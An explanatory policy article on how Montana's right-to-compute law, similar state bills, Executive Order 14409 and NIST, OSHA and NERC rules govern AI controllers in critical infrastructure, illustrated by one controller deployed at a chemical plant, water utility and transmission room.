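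Colorado's 2024 AI law defines a consequential decision as one about a person's access to things like jobs, loans or housing. If a court read the phrase the same way in Montana's law, the infrastructure paragraph would cover almost nothing, because valve controllers don't make decisions of that kind. A court would probably avoid a reading that made the paragraph pointless, but a company could still rely on another exclusion, for AI intended to "perform a narrow procedural task". Keeping a tank between two levels might seem to qualify, even though a mistake could flood a building.

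For a controller that the law does cover, the duty is still light:

- **Timing.** The deployer develops the policy after deploying the system, and the law sets no deadline.
- **Content.** The policy must consider a recognised framework but does not have to follow it.
- **Evidence.** The Act requires no test, simulation, fallback or outside review, and the deployer does not have to file the policy with anyone.
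- **Enforcement.** The Act contains no penalty for a deployer that fails to write one.

Another sentence allows a plan prepared under federal requirements to count as compliance, without stating that the plan has to mention AI. A utility might argue that its existing federal cybersecurity plan is enough, even though the plan predates the controller. The opposing argument is that the sentence only makes sense for a plan that manages the AI system's risks, and the text does not settle which reading is correct.

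### What the legislature took out

The first version of the bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), was much stricter. It would have required the deployer of any AI system controlling critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause. The deployer's risk management policy would have had to include a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, and the deployer would have had to review and test the policy every year.

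Such an annual test could have shown whether staff could still run the pumps by hand, though it would not have required a search for harmful false readings. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes how an amendment removed the shutdown requirement and left only the policy. The amended bill also added the word "critical" to its description of the AI systems covered, along with the undefined phrase about consequential decisions.

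Most of the Act, however, is meant to limit regulation of computing. State and local governments may restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act defines government action to include a "test" and a "permit". If a Montana city required every waterworks to test its AI controller with false readings in a simulator before using it, an opponent could challenge the rule under this provision.

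The city would have a reasonable defence, because protecting the public from contaminated water is an obvious public interest. However, the amendment made the city's case harder by changing the example of a compelling interest. The original bill's example was ensuring that people could shut the AI down and take back control, while the Act's is ensuring that an AI-controlled facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the city could still argue for a test. The Act does not affect federal rules.

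### States that have considered similar laws

No other state appears to have enacted Montana's infrastructure duty, though Ohio has come fairly close. A House committee there approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page still showed no vote by the full House in August.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would improve on Montana's law in two ways. Operators would have to make their risk management policy conform to a recognised framework, not just consider one. The duty would also apply to AI that controls critical infrastructure whether or not it makes consequential decisions, so it would clearly cover a setpoint controller unless the controller only carried out decisions that a person had already made. Operators could still write the policy after deployment,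 within a "reasonable period", and the bill prescribes no test. The bill also repeats the number 4200 from Montana's law.

South Carolina's H. 4657 would also require risk management policies (Barkley and Chinault, *Right to Compute Explained*). New Hampshire's version did not become law, and legislators sent it for further study (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*). An Idaho measure failed in committee (Gizmodo, *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*). More states may follow, because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state lawmakers, offers a *Right to Compute Act*. The model bill uses the same example of a compelling interest as Montana's law.

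California's SB 833 would have required a person to monitor AI controllers in real time and approve each action before it took effect (CalMatters, *SB 833*, 2025). If prior approval would seriously disrupt the system, the operator could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead. Staff would also have assessed the AI's performance, safety and vulnerabilities every year.

These duties would have applied only to state agencies, so a private chemical plant or a city waterworks would have had none. An earlier version would have required any organisation whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure to report serious AI failures, in urgent cases within four hours. The state Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). An Assembly committee blocked it on 13 August 2026.

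### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order's best-known part concerns government access to the most advanced models before their release, which is not a general safety test of AI.

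The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

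A small network that chooses pump speeds has no hacking ability to measure, so the review would not apply to it. If a plant supervisor is built on a covered language model, the government might have examined that model for its ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. But that examination would give the plant's owner no evidence about whether the supervisor responds safely to a blocked cooling pipe or a false temperature reading.

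Operators may still benefit from the order. CISA must help critical infrastructure operators, including local utilities, obtain cybersecurity tools, which could include access to covered models. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with AI companies and operators, to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate fixes. Getting patches sooner would help a waterworks with old equipment, but each patch changes the software that the AI controller depends on, so engineers would need to repeat at least some of their tests after installing one.

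### NIST's unfinished profile

Montana's law and Ohio's bill both refer to the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. On 7 April 2026, NIST announced work on a separate profile that would apply the framework to critical infrastructure. No draft seems to have appeared by late November.

Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, outline what it should contain. They explicitly include operational technology and industrial control systems, emphasise resistance to adversarial inputs at every stage of an AI system's life, and call for rigorous testing and fail-safe operation. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring system that engineers have hardened against adversarial input and that watches for conditions outside the range where they verified it. This monitoring is similar to the "unknown field" warning that ENEOS and Preferred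 Networks required in Japan.

The note also mentions digital twins, but as AI-powered tools for managing data centres during an emergency, not as places to test controllers. It does not yet give test methods or pass marks. Sheh and Stanley were still asking for examples of AI in infrastructure and of gaps in existing advice. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work.

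The main framework is also changing, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Montana's law requires a deployer's policy to consider the latest version, but it does not require a deployer that wrote its policy around version 1.0 to update that policy when the next version comes out.

NIST has also published a draft revision of its OT security guide. The announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), is dated 21 September and lists additions on water systems, building automation, freight rail and network monitoring, among other subjects. AI is not on that list. The public could comment on the draft until 30 November.

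### The same controller at three sites

Suppose a vendor sells the same learned controller to three customers in Montana. Every five minutes, the controller reads the plant's sensors and chooses a setpoint for conventional controllers to carry out. The vendor retrains it monthly and has tested it with random sensor noise, but nobody has searched for the most damaging false readings.

At a chemical plant, an AI controller sets the cooling temperature of a reactor. The site holds enough dangerous material to come under OSHA's process safety management standard, so engineers must complete a management-of-change review before they switch the controller on. They must also train the operators and, because the change alters the plant's safety information, carry out a pre-startup safety review. The controller's monthly updates are harder to classify. The site must complete 12 management-of-change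 reviews a year if each update counts as a change, but none if each counts as a replacement in kind.

A city water utility that serves 20,000 people uses the same product to choose target levels for its storage tanks. Federal law requires no review before the controller starts operating, although state rules may require approval for major changes to a waterworks. The utility's next five-yearly assessment must cover automated systems. If the utility finished its last assessment just before installing the controller, the controller could run about 60 versions of the model before the next assessment is due.

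In a transmission control room, the AI controller chooses voltage setpoints for power stations while certified operators remain on duty. The room has NERC's highest impact rating, so the utility has to authorise the new software, test its effect on security controls and record any difference between the test environment and the real one. The utility may have to repeat these steps each month when the controller receives new weights, depending on whether it records the weights as a software change.

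All three sites appear on Montana's list of critical infrastructure facilities. If the controller counts as critical AI, each customer must write a risk management policy after installing it. Each might claim that a plan it already has under federal law is enough: the chemical plant's accident-prevention plan, the water utility's emergency plan or the transmission company's cybersecurity plan. Executive Order 14409 adds no duties at any of the three sites.

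An attacker might be able to make one sensor read too low. The chemical plant's engineers are the most likely to have considered this, because their hazard analysis must deal with failures of the controls. The transmission company's security controls should make the attack harder. The water utility might have neither considered the attack nor made it harder. None of the three customers had to test the controller in a simulated plant with deliberately chosen false readings, and a mistake at the water utility could affect a whole city's drinking water.

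### Whether AI controllers need their own rule

Supporters of the existing approach can point to the chemical plant, where OSHA's standard requires engineers to review a neural network before they use it, even though the standard never mentions neural networks. A general rule also covers controllers that a definition of AI would miss, such as the equation-based predictive controller that falls outside Montana's law. It leaves the details to people who know the plant, and regulators do not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changes.

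Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation of new technology, argue that existing law "already addresses most of the issues raised in AI policy debates." They want governments to regulate harmful conduct instead of computing itself. One of their exceptions is critical infrastructure, where they accept that lawmakers can require risk management and ways for people to override the AI. Montana's final law requires less than that.

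The first argument for a dedicated rule is that a change review can miss dangers from an AI controller. Management of change works best when someone replaces a part on a known date and can describe how the new part behaves. Retraining a controller may not count as a change, and a controller that nobody has altered can still act dangerously when it receives an unfamiliar combination of readings. A reviewer who does not know about these problems has no reason to ask about them, and the existing rules do not list the questions to ask.

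Supporters of California's bill wanted people to supervise the AI directly. *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI Used*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the bill's human oversight a commonsense safeguard. But approving every action would be demanding, because a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. The person approving them may also see the same false readings as the AI.

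The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that operational resilience should become a central aim of AI security policy. It focuses mainly on attackers who use AI rather than on faulty AI controllers, but resilience would help against both. The first version of Montana's bill would have required operators to test one form of resilience, the ability to run a facility without its AI.

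The two positions are partly compatible. OSHA could state that retraining a controller counts as a change and that the review must include tests with false readings. The same tests could apply to conventional controllers, so the rule would not need to define AI. This would do little for water systems, which have no comparable federal review. Congress or the states would have to create one, and small utilities would need help to carry it out.
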